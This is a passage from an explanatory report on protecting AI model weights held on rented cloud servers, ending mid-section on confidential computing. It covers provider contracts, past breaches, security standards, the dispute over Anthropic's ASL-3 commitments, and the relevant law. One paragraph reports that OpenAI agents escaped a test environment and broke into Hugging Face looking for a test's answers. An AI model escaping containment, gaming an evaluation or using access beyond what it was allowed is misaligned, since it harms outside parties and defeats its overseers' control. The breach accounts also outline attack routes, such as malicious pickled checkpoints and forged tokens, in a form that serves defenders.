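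Many clusters also save checkpoints to a file system that every server can reach. AWS Labs recommends FSx for Lustre because it is fast enough for large training jobs. AWS runs the file system, and the developer decides which users and servers can open the files. Checkpoints may also be on disks attached to individual servers. Until August 2025, HyperPod encrypted these disks only with its own keys, but customers can now choose keys they control (AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod now supports customer managed KMS keys for EBS volumes* (2025)). These keys are still in an AWS service, and the customer must let HyperPod use them.

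For long-term storage, the software periodically saves a complete checkpoint to S3. AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* warns of both theft and sabotage. The feature reads checkpoints with a Python tool called pickle, which can run any code hidden in a file. An attacker who could write to the storage but had no access to the cluster could replace a checkpoint with a malicious one, then wait for the cluster to load it after a failure. The attacker's code would then run on the training servers, where it might copy or change the weights.

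AWS makes customers responsible for defending against this attack. It tells developers to give only the training cluster access to the checkpoint storage, log who uses it, and choose storage names carefully so that nobody can hijack them. This follows the shared responsibility model, since customers control S3 permissions. The arrangement is a little uncomfortable, though, because AWS chose the feature's file format, which has a well-known weakness.

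AWS's promise about staff access is weaker for S3 than for the servers. The Nitro clause covers servers and the encrypted disks attached to them but does not mention S3. AWS states on a separate privacy page that it prohibits its staff from accessing customer data remotely and designs its systems to prevent this, but it allows exceptions. A developer that wants stronger protection can encrypt the checkpoint before uploading it and keep the key elsewhere. The servers would need that key to resume training, so the developer would also have to protect it while sending it to them.

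The developer has to delete checkpoints it no longer needs. If the developer ends its agreement with AWS, AWS generally leaves its content in place for 30 days under the standard terms so that the developer can retrieve it. After a customer closes its account, AWS deletes the content according to each service's procedures.

### What the contracts promise

AWS is much more cautious in its standard contract than in its descriptions of Nitro. In the June 2026 version, it promises "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content". It provides its services "as is" and gives no warranty that content will be secure. Customers must configure the services properly, protect their accounts and make their own backups.

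Neither side is liable for lost profits or for the value of the customer's content. For most other losses, AWS's liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the claim. AWS revised these terms in September 2025 to refer to limits under applicable law, so a court in some places might award more.

Under these terms, the victim of a weight theft would recover very little, because the standard contract excludes the value of content altogether. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, so a 12-month cap would be high if its contract used the standard wording. But if the theft resulted from a failure in S3, the cap would depend on the storage fees, which are tiny compared with the cost of the chips.

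In its Service Terms, AWS promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data linked to the customer's account, to compete with the customer's products. At least where the standard terms apply, this addresses the worry in Anthropic's prospectus that hosts may learn about the company's business from its computing needs. AWS may still use information about how customers use a service to improve that service.

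Terms on breach notices and audits are clearest for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud that AWS operates inside the European Union. In a December 2025 addendum, AWS (2025) promises to notify customers of a security incident "without undue delay". The addendum defines an incident as a breach affecting "Customer Data", meaning personal data. Model weights would often fall outside that definition, although they can contain personal information memorized from training data. A developer that wants a firm promise that AWS will report any theft of its weights should therefore negotiate one.

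The same addendum lets customers read audit reports but gives them little control over the audits. Independent auditors examine AWS's security, including the physical security of its data centers, at least once a year. AWS chooses and pays the auditors, and customers can see the report if they sign a confidentiality agreement. A customer that wants to conduct its own audit must first instruct AWS to carry out its regular audit. The customer can request a different audit, but if AWS refuses, the customer's remedy is to end the contract, which is little help to a developer short of computing capacity.

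The addendum makes more specific security promises than the ordinary agreement. AWS must review staff access rights at least every three months, require two-factor authentication for remote access, test its network for weaknesses and make data on old disks unrecoverable before disposing of them. AWS can change these standards only if the overall level of security stays at least as high.

### Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave

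Microsoft has a version of the shared responsibility model for AI. It separates the platform that runs an AI model, the application built around it, and the way people use that application. When a company buys a finished assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, Microsoft handles most of the security duties for the platform and application, and the company controls who may use the assistant and with what data. A developer that trains its own model on Microsoft's machines has most of the duties it would have on EC2. Microsoft's version mainly helps businesses that use AI models, since it covers problems such as an assistant showing employees documents they should not see.

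Google argues that dividing duties between provider and customer is not enough, and it calls its alternative "shared fate". Google gives cloud customers secure default settings and ready-made configurations, helps them assess their risks, and works with insurers that offer them cyber insurance. Customers still have to manage their own data and permissions, but Google accepts some responsibility for making this easier to do correctly. This approach seems more useful for a customer without a large security team.

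CoreWeave rents out whole bare-metal servers and manages them through Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines. Separate Nvidia data processing unit cards help keep customers' networks and storage apart, much as Nitro cards do for AWS. Bare metal avoids the risk of a shared hypervisor, but a customer with direct access to the hardware may be able to tamper with its firmware. CoreWeave therefore has to check and clean each server thoroughly before another customer gets it. CoreWeave also leases many of its data centers, so a landlord may perform some of the duties in the "building and power" row.

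### Does the model shift blame onto customers?

Critics of shared responsibility argue that customers often don't understand which security duties are theirs. Cisco writes that "surprisingly few people understand the model" and that even fewer apply it correctly, but it gives no figures. Cisco also sells security products to these customers, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem.

Tenable, a security company with a similar interest, did publish some. According to KodeKloud, Tenable found in 2025 that 91 percent of SageMaker users had at least one notebook (a workspace for writing and running code) whose default settings gave the user full control of the machine. AWS's model makes customers responsible for this risky setting, but it is hard to put all the blame on them when AWS chose it as the default and so many of them have it.

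AWS replies that the division gives customers flexibility and control while relieving them of a lot of work. It offers detailed security guides, and its *Configure security in Amazon SageMaker AI* states that outside auditors regularly test AWS's side. A good argument for this position is that AWS often cannot tell whether a setting is a mistake. Some customers want a storage folder to be public, and engineers often need full control of a machine to install software. Nitro also makes it harder for AWS to inspect what customers are doing on their servers, which many customers want.

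This is a convincing reason to let customers make the final choice, but it does not justify an unsafe default. AWS can make the safer setting the default and require customers to turn it off deliberately, as it did in April 2023 when it began blocking public access to new S3 storage buckets.

Both customers and cloud providers have made mistakes that led to breaches. The 2019 Capital One breach began with a firewall that Capital One, the customer, had configured badly, while the Storm-0558 hackers in 2023 used a Microsoft signing key that customers had no way to protect. Provider failures are the more serious problem for frontier developers, because these developers have security teams that can manage their own settings. They have few ways to detect a mistake inside the provider's systems, and under terms like AWS's standard ones, they would bear nearly all of the loss.

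## Three cloud security failures: Capital One, Storm-0558 and the Nvidia Container Toolkit

### Capital One

Capital One, one of the largest US banks, began moving its computing to the public cloud, mostly AWS, in about 2015. In March 2019, an intruder got past a firewall that the bank had misconfigured on its rented servers and copied customer records from its S3 storage. International Business Times identifies the intruder as Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee. She had left Amazon in 2016 and broke in as an outsider.

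The firewall screened web traffic, but Capital One had set it up in a way that let an outsider make it fetch temporary login credentials from an internal AWS service and pass them on. Those credentials gave access to far more storage than a firewall needs. AWS leaves both firewall rules and permissions to the customer, so under its division of duties Capital One was responsible for both mistakes.

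Capital One did not notice the theft for about four months. In July, a stranger told the bank, through its address for security reports, that some of its stored data seemed to be on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The FBI arrested Thompson that month, and a jury convicted her in 2022. The theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to ORX News. Most of the records came from credit card applications.

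In August 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before its move to the cloud and for being slow to correct the problems afterwards (OCC, 2020). The law firm Fox Rothschild (2020) reports that the OCC also criticized the design of some of the bank's network security controls. The fine was the first significant penalty on a bank over a data breach, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020).

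Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had to improve its risk management and internal controls, and the Federal Reserve gave its board 90 days to submit a written plan (CIO Dive). The bank spent more than $100 million responding to the breach and later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a lawsuit by customers.

The OCC was dealing with a bank it supervises, so its penalty doesn't settle whether Amazon shared the blame. US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued that it did, and in October 2019 they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They argued mainly that the AWS service that supplied the credentials answered any request from the server, even one an outsider had tricked the server into making. Google and Microsoft had already added a check to their equivalent services that made this trick much harder. Amazon called the accusation baseless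 and blamed the misconfigured firewall.

AWS released a version of the service with a stronger check the following month, but the old version kept working unless customers turned it off themselves. AWS did not make the safer version the default for newly released types of server until mid-2024. I think the senators were right about the default, and Amazon's change supports them. But the safer version would not have corrected the bank's overly broad permissions, which would still have been dangerous if an attacker had found another way in.

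### Storm-0558

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that other services accept in place of a password. The system signs each token with a secret key, and anyone who steals that key can forge tokens for every account it covers.

In May 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key to read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major security incidents.

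Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it work for business email accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

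Microsoft never established how the group got the key, although it investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023, it published a blog post naming a crash dump, a copy of memory saved when a system fails, as the most probable source. It soon realized that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November. But it did not correct the post until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Storm-0558 had also broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence.

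The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion through its own alert for unusual access to its mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", and contacted Microsoft on June 16. The alert depended on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive license, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft took ten more days to realize that the group was forging tokens, because it first assumed a more ordinary theft of passwords or devices. On Microsoft's early advice, British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant.

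The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. One victim was Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the export controls on AI chips. Many victims without the license could not find out exactly what the group had read, because Microsoft turned on the detailed log for them only after the discovery.

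The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Other large providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The Board could not impose fines, but it recommended that Microsoft consider postponing new cloud features until security had improved substantially, and that all providers include basic logs at no extra charge.

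Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in late June 2023 and announced the next month that it would give more customers detailed logs at no extra charge. It also started a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) reports that Microsoft made significant efforts to remove outdated technology and improve basic security. This account carries some weight because Joyce served on the Board that criticized the company. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

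Exchange Online is finished software rather than rented infrastructure, and Microsoft was confident that the intruders had reached only email. The breach still matters for IaaS because a developer also depends on the provider's identity systems. Its engineers use tokens to open storage and control servers, and it has to trust the provider to protect the keys that sign those tokens. The Board found that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws in their own infrastructure when the fix requires nothing from customers, so the developer may not hear about weaknesses in these systems.

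### The Nvidia Container Toolkit

Cloud companies often run AI programs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and keeps it apart from other programs on the same machine. Containers share one operating system, so they use fewer resources than virtual machines but are less strongly separated from each other. The Nvidia Container Toolkit is software that gives containers access to the machine's GPUs.

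The security company Wiz found serious flaws in the toolkit in 2024 and 2025. In both cases, a malicious container could break out and take control of the server underneath. If several customers shared that server, the attacker could reach the others' data and models. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (October 2024) that an attacker could also tamper with data, so sabotage was possible as well as theft.

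Wiz estimated that the 2024 flaw affected more than 35 percent of cloud environments. Many of the affected customers ran the toolkit on machines that they shared with nobody, so fewer were at risk from other customers. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and it released another in early 2025.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describe using one flaw to compromise more than ten cloud providers, with very different results. At Microsoft's Azure Container Instances, they could not reach any other customer. At Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, they got limited access to data, and the company's monitoring detected them. At Paperspace, which DigitalOcean owns, they could reach every customer's models, passwords and source code.

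This is good evidence that a host's design matters as much as the flaw itself. All three companies ran the same faulty software, but Azure had other barriers behind it. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the report on the 2025 flaw, recommends separating customers with at least one barrier stronger than containers, such as virtual machines. Wiz sells cloud security products, but its tests support this advice.

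Wiz reported the 2025 flaw to Nvidia on May 17 through a hacking competition in Berlin, and Nvidia published a fix on July 15. As with Nvidia's drivers, customers who run their own software usually have to install such fixes themselves. On a managed service, the provider does some of the work. Wiz noted that AWS released corrected server images for its managed container service after the 2024 flaw. Customers still had to move their servers to the new version. No regulator appears to have penalized Nvidia or any of the hosts. The break-ins that Wiz describes were its own tests.

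Some hosts were slow to update. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested 25 providers, mainly neoclouds, between April and July 2026. Hedgehog, a networking company, notes that SemiAnalysis used the 2025 flaw to take over a server at one of them a year after the fix came out.

Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, report that weaknesses at various providers exposed information belonging to banks, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. At one provider, they could run their own code on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated using two accounts they controlled. The providers fixed the problems within SemiAnalysis's 90-day deadline. According to the article, such weaknesses are one reason that frontier labs rent bare-metal clusters and generally let the operator see their systems but not change them.

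### Intrusions at AI companies in 2026

Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, had two intrusions in October 2026. In the first, criminals used stolen internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them, then ran an unauthorized job on the machines, according to the company's notice quoted in Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

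For a small number of accounts, the stolen material included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links these losses to the first intrusion, so it is not clear that any weights leaked through the cloud provider. 杨 (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened. But Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, did not hear about the incident until November 2, nine days later. Notion's own users therefore relied on a cloud provider two companies removed from them.

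In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its servers, took cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI later established that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to a security test.

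The same agents also attacked a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud platform for AI. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the agents had exploited a gap in the customer's code rather than a flaw in Modal's systems. That makes the weakness the customer's responsibility, as in the Capital One case.

### What the failures would have meant for model weights

A developer that made Capital One's mistakes could have had complete checkpoints stolen from S3. Ordinary storage encryption would probably not have prevented this, because Capital One encrypted its data and the stolen credentials allowed the intruder to decrypt it. The intrusion went undetected for four months, which would have been enough time to copy even a very large model. The developer could have prevented the theft by giving each program access only to the storage it needed. An alarm for unusually large downloads might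 also have caught it early.

A stolen signing key that worked for storage would be much harder for a developer to defend against. The intruder could pose as an engineer with permission to read the checkpoints. Strong passwords and two-factor login would not help, because a forged token makes it look as if the engineer has already logged in. Protections like AWS's Nitro, which keep the provider's staff out of the servers, would not help either, because the intruder would be using the storage service in the normal way. If the provider's key service accepted the same token, it would also decrypt the files. Encrypting checkpoints before upload would still help if the provider's identity system could not grant access to the encryption key.

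The danger from the Nvidia flaws would depend on how the developer rented its machines. A dedicated cluster like Anthropic's in Indiana has no other customers who could break out of their containers. A small developer using containers on shared servers could have lost its weights to anyone who rented space on the same machine. Models in use are particularly exposed because one server often holds a complete copy.

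Even on a dedicated cluster, an attacker could take over a server from inside the developer's own account if an engineer ran a container from an untrustworthy source. The attacker could then probably read the checkpoints on the shared file system.

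## Anthropic's security standard for model weights kept on other companies' servers

Anthropic publishes a security standard for its model weights, called ASL-3, and applies it even to copies on servers it does not own. No company can protect its weights from everyone, so a security standard has to specify which attackers it should stop. The usual ranking of attackers comes from RAND, a US research institute.

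### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, each for a stronger kind of attacker than the last. It describes the attackers partly by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
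| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading hacking organizations, mostly state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those organizations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

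A system at any of the first four security levels (SL1 to SL4) should be likely to stop the attackers that level is meant for. At SL5, where attackers may have a hundred times the budget of those at SL4, the system only has to be plausibly able to stop them. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by the security company Irregular, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report.

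A developer can carry out some of the recommended measures alone, such as reducing the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access to them. Others depend on the data center's operator, which controls physical access to the machines and so has to guard the building, vet its technicians and watch for tampering. To stop the strongest attackers, Nevo and colleagues recommend measures that a tenant can request but the operator would have to install: physical limits on how much data can leave the network that holds the weights, completely isolated networks for training, special hardware that can run a model without releasing its weights, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a machine works on it.

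In 2025, developers were a long way from that. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI that May, mentions that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

### Plans for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is trying to make the top level, SL5, something a company could build. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants US AI developers to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Developers can only do this if the slowest work is already done, so the first version of the group's standard concentrates on buildings, hardware purchases and staff skills that take years to arrange, with 2028 or 2029 as the target. Some of the standard's requirements are close to what government agencies do, and private companies may need government help to meet them.

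MATS, a research training program, reports that the SL5 team is prototyping mock data centers with frontier developers and that more than 100 security specialists have contributed to the work. In July 2026, the team's head, Lisa Thiergart, presented its standard at a NIST (2026) workshop as an "overlay", which is an existing catalog of security controls adapted for one kind of system. Other speakers presented a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for AI data centers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST.

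The SL3 standard could well make more difference in the next few years. Some of the smaller clouds that SemiAnalysis tested in 2026 had weaknesses that attackers much less capable than a state could exploit. A shared standard would at least give customers a requirement to put in their contracts. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centers and recommended building one in stages, starting from current best practice. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published security requirements for platforms that host AI, covering both training and models in use (Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*). These requirements are a technical specification that no law obliges a host to follow.

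Securing weights also does not protect the knowledge of how to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal that knowledge and proposes five more levels for protecting it. A competitor may need only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen to get it, so much of this protection has to happen in the developer's own offices rather than at the host.

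### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ties a model's protections to its abilities. The version in force in May 2025 required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out, and activated ASL-3 as a precaution (Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)).

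Under the security part of ASL-3, Anthropic promises to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the attackers this covers: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that attack many targets at once with known methods. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks on unknown flaws.

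ASL-3 also excludes many employees from the threats it promises to protect against. A footnote limits the promise to "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access, is a "sophisticated" insider and out of scope. ASL-3 is therefore weaker on insider threats than RAND's SL3, which is meant to deal with insiders as well as criminal syndicates.

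Anthropic added this exclusion on May 14, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) describes the change on its policy page as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". Critics objected that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this is more likely to happen through a trick that gets around the safeguards than through theft. It also argues that employees add little risk because few of them could steal the weights. The weak point in this argument is that a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could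 not withdraw it afterwards.

### How ASL-3 works on rented machines

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3 and had 5.2 percent of its employees working in security or related jobs. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company devices block software that Anthropic has not approved, and changes to sensitive code need extra review.

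The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a low limit makes them slow to steal. Copying 2 terabytes takes 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the developer time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and has not published the speeds. Such limits work well against an intruder coming in over the network, but they would not stop a technician who walked out with a disk or a host that copied the traffic from its own cables.

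The policy requires Anthropic to document how its models will also meet the standard on machines owned by other companies. Anthropic names nine controls that partners must have: multi-factor login, code review by several people, access based on job role, integrity checks, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests, and approval before anyone gets access to a model. These controls are sensible, but none specifically addresses physical access to the server. Anthropic has not published documentation showing how each host meets these requirements.

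### Could a cloud provider take the weights?

Oliver Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* in November 2025 on LessWrong, the forum he runs. Habryka notes that ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams and does not exempt those at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Because these companies offer Claude in many regions, they must have copies of its weights in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive approved a theft, the company's team could get to the machines, alter the access logs, or quietly send Anthropic's next server request to a machine it had prepared. Habryka thinks a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty. If so, Anthropic would be breaking its own policy.

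Habryka's complaint is that Anthropic was not doing what it had promised. Habryka wanted people to stop relying on companies to hold themselves to such promises, but does not call the arrangement especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He would not discuss particular partnerships. In a follow-up, he pointed to the May 2025 footnote about sophisticated insiders.

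Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, first answered that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy because of that footnote. Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve a theft at current levels of AI capability. Habryka objected that nobody would expect "insiders" to include another company's executives. He estimated that this reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, instead of the 50 to 100 that readers would assume.

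Karnofsky then narrowed the exclusion, defining a sophisticated insider as someone with *authorized* access to the weights. Under this definition, Anthropic's promise still covers theft by a provider's technician who has only physical access to the machine. Karnofsky believed Anthropic was highly protected against such people too, but was not certain how hard it would be for them to extract the weights. This defense differed from Karnofsky's original one, and it left the two disagreeing mainly about what a person with physical access can do.

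### How strong is Habryka's case?

Habryka has the better argument on the wording. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the change on the grounds that few *employees* could steal a model. The definition also depends on access to systems that process weights, rather than authorized access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky admitted not knowing why Anthropic had worded it that way. Karnofsky's reading has some support, because security specialists often use "insider" for anyone an organization trusts with access, including contractors, as does a page Karnofsky cited from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka also asked Claude and Google's Gemini, and both answers supported Habryka's reading, but they are weak evidence of what Anthropic meant.

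Whether a host could do it is harder to settle and probably differs between hosts. Because of Nitro, the attack on AWS servers would need either physical tampering, which NCC Group's review did not cover, or a change to Nitro itself. The memory in an AI chip is also harder to tap than ordinary server memory because it is in the same package as the processor. But the weights have to get there from storage, over cables that the host owns, and an executive who could order changes to both hardware and software would have several places to attempt the attack. Habryka's conclusion that this would be fairly easy and Karnofsky's that it would be difficult are both informed guesses.

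The motive for theft looks weak, given Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic and the size of its contracts with them. Habryka estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies has a capable team, but only about a 6 percent chance that any would think a theft worth the risk within a year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. That is a good reason not to worry too much about this scenario, but it does not answer the complaint, because Anthropic's promise to be protected against corporate espionage teams is about its defenses, not its hosts' good behavior.

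A bribed technician or a criminal group that breaks into a provider is more likely than a plot by Amazon's leadership, and ASL-3 covers the first two if Karnofsky's final reading is right. It would probably not cover an attack on Anthropic like Storm-0558's on Microsoft. Habryka has shown that the policy was unclear about the people with the best physical access to the weights, but not that those people could obtain them. Anthropic has not published enough to show that they couldn't.

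### The current policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but this did not settle the argument. Version 3.4, in force since July, contains neither the list of attackers nor the footnote. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections but cannot guarantee that they will always be enough. It now describes its defenses in regular Risk Reports. The February edition has an appendix on weight security (Anthropic), and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic changed that appendix in August because of progress in AI hacking, although the policy has no formal threshold for hacking ability.

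Anthropic has weakened its security promise for more dangerous models to a recommendation. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research required at least a security standard that would stop theft by states. Under version 3.4, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

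Under the new recommendations, developers that belong to a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". This bears on the dispute with Habryka because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models as well as hosting Claude. If such a regime existed and included them, Anthropic could meet its own recommendation without protecting its weights from them.

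Anthropic (2026) also publishes security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In October 2026 it added data center physical security and platform security to a list of improvements it wants mostly finished by July 2027, because both matter more as it installs its own machines. It has also built a small, extremely secure prototype of its working environment, cut off from outside networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but the prototype had mostly tested how much productivity would be lost and had not focused on physical security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a study of whether confidential computing could protect the whole development process as a candidate project, but the company chose two others in April.

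In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, as its chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Who has the legal duty?

In the United States, the main AI safety laws make the developer responsible for protecting weights. In the European Union, the developer must protect its models, and the cloud provider has a separate duty to secure its own systems.

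| Rule | Who it binds | Protection | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Within 15 days, but for stolen weights only if someone dies or is hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large AI developers | Publish a safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
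| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general models | Adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure | Serious security breaches within five days, under the code |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Cloud and data center providers, among others | Manage risks to their own systems | First warning to the authorities within 24 hours |

California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own level of security. A developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", which covers a cloud provider's staff whether they count as internal or external. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A dispute like Habryka's could therefore reach California's attorney general, but only if it concerned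 the framework a developer publishes under the law. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document from the RSP.

Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not in itself an incident the developer has to report if nobody was hurt. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would count any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This rule is better because the authorities would hear about a theft while they might still be able to limit the harm.

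New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives developers less time to report. Neither law requires a host to protect another company's weights. Google, for instance, has duties for its own Gemini models but not for the copies of Claude in its data centers, which are Anthropic's responsibility.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect both the model and the "physical infrastructure of the model", with no exemption for infrastructure that someone else owns. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code must say which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and commit to protecting the weights in storage, in transit and in use. A developer that rents servers can meet many of these requirements only through its contract with the host.

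NIS2 requires large cloud providers themselves to manage the risks to their systems, including risks from their own suppliers. Providers can face fines of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The directive does not mention model weights, but securing the servers also protects the weights on them. The overlap in the EU's rules is useful because a theft from a European data center could put both the cloud provider and the AI developer under investigation.

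That overlap probably does not apply to the largest training clusters, because NIS2 covers services offered in the EU, while sites such as New Carlisle and Abilene serve American developers in the United States. At those sites, the host's duty to protect the weights comes mainly from its contract.

Even in Europe, a host may not tell the developer that its weights have been stolen. NIS2 requires a provider to tell customers about a serious incident, where appropriate, if it is likely to disrupt the service they receive, but a thief can copy the weights without disrupting the service. The provider would probably have to inform the authorities, but the developer's own five-day reporting deadline under the code begins only when the developer learns of the breach.

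## Confidential computing: keeping the provider out of the customer's data

Cloud providers have long encrypted data on disks and networks, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that a user's question to an AI model and the model's weights then sit in memory unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are still too slow for large AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

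With confidential computing, the chip decrypts data only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that the operating system and hypervisor never receive, and it turns off debugging tools that could reveal the TEE's activity. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine this way. Protecting the GPU alone would usually not be enough, because the main processor handles the weights before passing them to the GPU (Hazy Research, *Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025).

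The customer also needs proof, called attestation, that the protection is on, because a dishonest provider could lie about it. When the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software it loads, puts the hashes in a report, and signs the report with a key tied to the chipmaker. Anyone can then check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes match software they have approved.

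### Following one key

Suppose a developer wants to run a finished model on a rented server. The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe works roughly like this:

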